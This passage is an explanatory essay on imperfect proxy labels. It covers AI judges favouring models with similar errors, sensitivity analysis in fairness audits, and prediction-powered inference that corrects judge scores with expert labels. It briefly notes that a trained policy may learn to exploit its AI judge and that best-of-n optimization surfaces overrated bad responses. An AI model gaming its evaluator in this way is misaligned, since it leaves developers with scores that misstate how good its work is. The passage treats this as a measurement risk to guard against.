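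The similarity also affects grading. Across nine AI judges and 39 models, the judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge rated 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, answering 51% correctly compared with the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

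Diversity helps in some settings. Goel and colleagues found that weak-to-strong training produced larger gains when the teacher and student made different mistakes. A developer could also combine measures that are less alike than two language models, such as a program's test results, an expert's opinion and a record of what happened after people used the program. But a developer can't measure how similar the errors are without knowing which answers are wrong. They can confirm that the measures are independent on questions with known answers, but have to assume that this holds for other questions.

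One of the agents' methods from the weak-to-strong study is close to latent-class analysis. It treats the correct label as hidden, estimates when the weak teacher is likely to be wrong, and combines that estimate with the strong model's own predictions. The method scored 0.78 on the chat data but produced no clear improvement on Claude Sonnet 4. Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute the poor result to the strong model's predictions, which were too weak in the new setting to correct many labels.

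### How wrong would the proxy have to be?

An auditor who can't measure a proxy's error can still use sensitivity analysis to ask how large the error would have to be to change a conclusion.

Suppose a program's records show that 60% of the people it selected from group A were seriously ill, and 70% of those from group B. The 10-point gap suggests that people in group B had to be sicker to get in. But perhaps some of the records are wrong. If the error in each group's rate is at most δ, the true gap is somewhere between

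10 points − 2δ and 10 points + 2δ

The conclusion holds as long as δ is less than 5 points. If the auditor also knows that the records omit some illnesses but contain no false ones, the true rates can only be higher than the recorded ones. The smallest possible gap is then 10 points − δ, the same as if a more accurate measurement had halved δ, so the conclusion holds for any δ below 10 points.

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, extended this to many definitions of fairness and several kinds of bias at once. An auditor draws a diagram of what causes what, sets a limit on the size of each bias, and adds any other known facts. Software then finds the smallest and largest values of the fairness measure that fit the data. Biases can interact, so their joint effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Every standard fairness dataset the researchers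 examined had at least one of the three biases they studied, and 69% had a doubtful proxy label.

Realistic amounts of bias often made the range of possible values too wide to be useful. The most robust definition was demographic parity, which requires a model to select the same share of each group. It doesn't refer to outcomes, so an error in the outcome label can't affect it, but it also can't show whether the model selected the people in need. Measures that compare the outcomes of people who received the same prediction, such as the calibration test in the hospital audit, are the most informative about need but also the most fragile, because they rely most on a trustworthy label.

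Fawkes and colleagues provide a way to calculate how a given amount of error would affect the result, but the auditor has to decide how much error is plausible. The simulations of offending had the same limitation. Sensitivity analysis is most useful when it would take either an implausibly large error or only a tiny one to overturn the result.

For a reward model, a limit on the error rate in ordinary responses offers less protection as optimization increases, because drawing more responses makes a rare bad one more likely to appear. If at most 1% of a policy's responses are bad ones that the proxy scores too highly, best-of-64 could still return one up to 47% of the time.

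### Correcting many cheap labels with a few trusted ones

If trusted labels are expensive but not impossible to get, there is no need to choose between a few good measurements and many poor ones. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines them. Suppose f is the label from an AI judge and Y is the trusted label. The judge labels N cases, and experts label a separate random sample of n cases, which the judge labels too. The estimate of the average trusted label is

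(average of f over the N cases) − (average of f − Y over the n cases)

The first part is precise but possibly biased, and the second part estimates the bias and removes it.

For example, suppose an AI judge approves 80% of 10,000 responses. Experts approve 140 of 200 other responses (70%), and the judge approves 164 of the same 200 (82%). The judge's rate is 12 points higher than the experts', so the estimated expert approval rate for the 10,000 responses is 80 − 12 = 68%.

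The experts' labels alone would give 70%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. If the judge wrongly approved 28 of the 200 responses and wrongly rejected 4, the combined estimate has a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the judge, experts would have had to label about 280 responses to be equally precise, so the judge saved about 80 expert labels, a modest saving. A judge that made fewer mistakes would save more, and a very poor one could make the estimate less precise than the experts' labels alone.

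The method doesn't require the judge to be right or its errors to be independent of anyone else's, but the labeled sample must be random and come from the same population as the other cases. A developer can't correct this month's judge scores with last month's expert labels if training has changed the policy since then, because the policy may have learned to exploit the judge. A fairness audit also needs enough trusted labels in every group it compares. If a group makes up 5% of the 200 responses, it has only 10 expert labels, and the standard error of its correction is about 12 points, as large as the bias.

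Without trusted labels, nobody can calculate the second part of the formula, which leaves only the judge's average, with an unknown bias. Untrustworthy labels don't solve this. If hurried readers approve the same persuasive wrong answers as the judge, the average of f − Y will be close to zero. The formula will then give a precise estimate of how often hurried readers would approve responses, which may be very different from how often the responses are correct.
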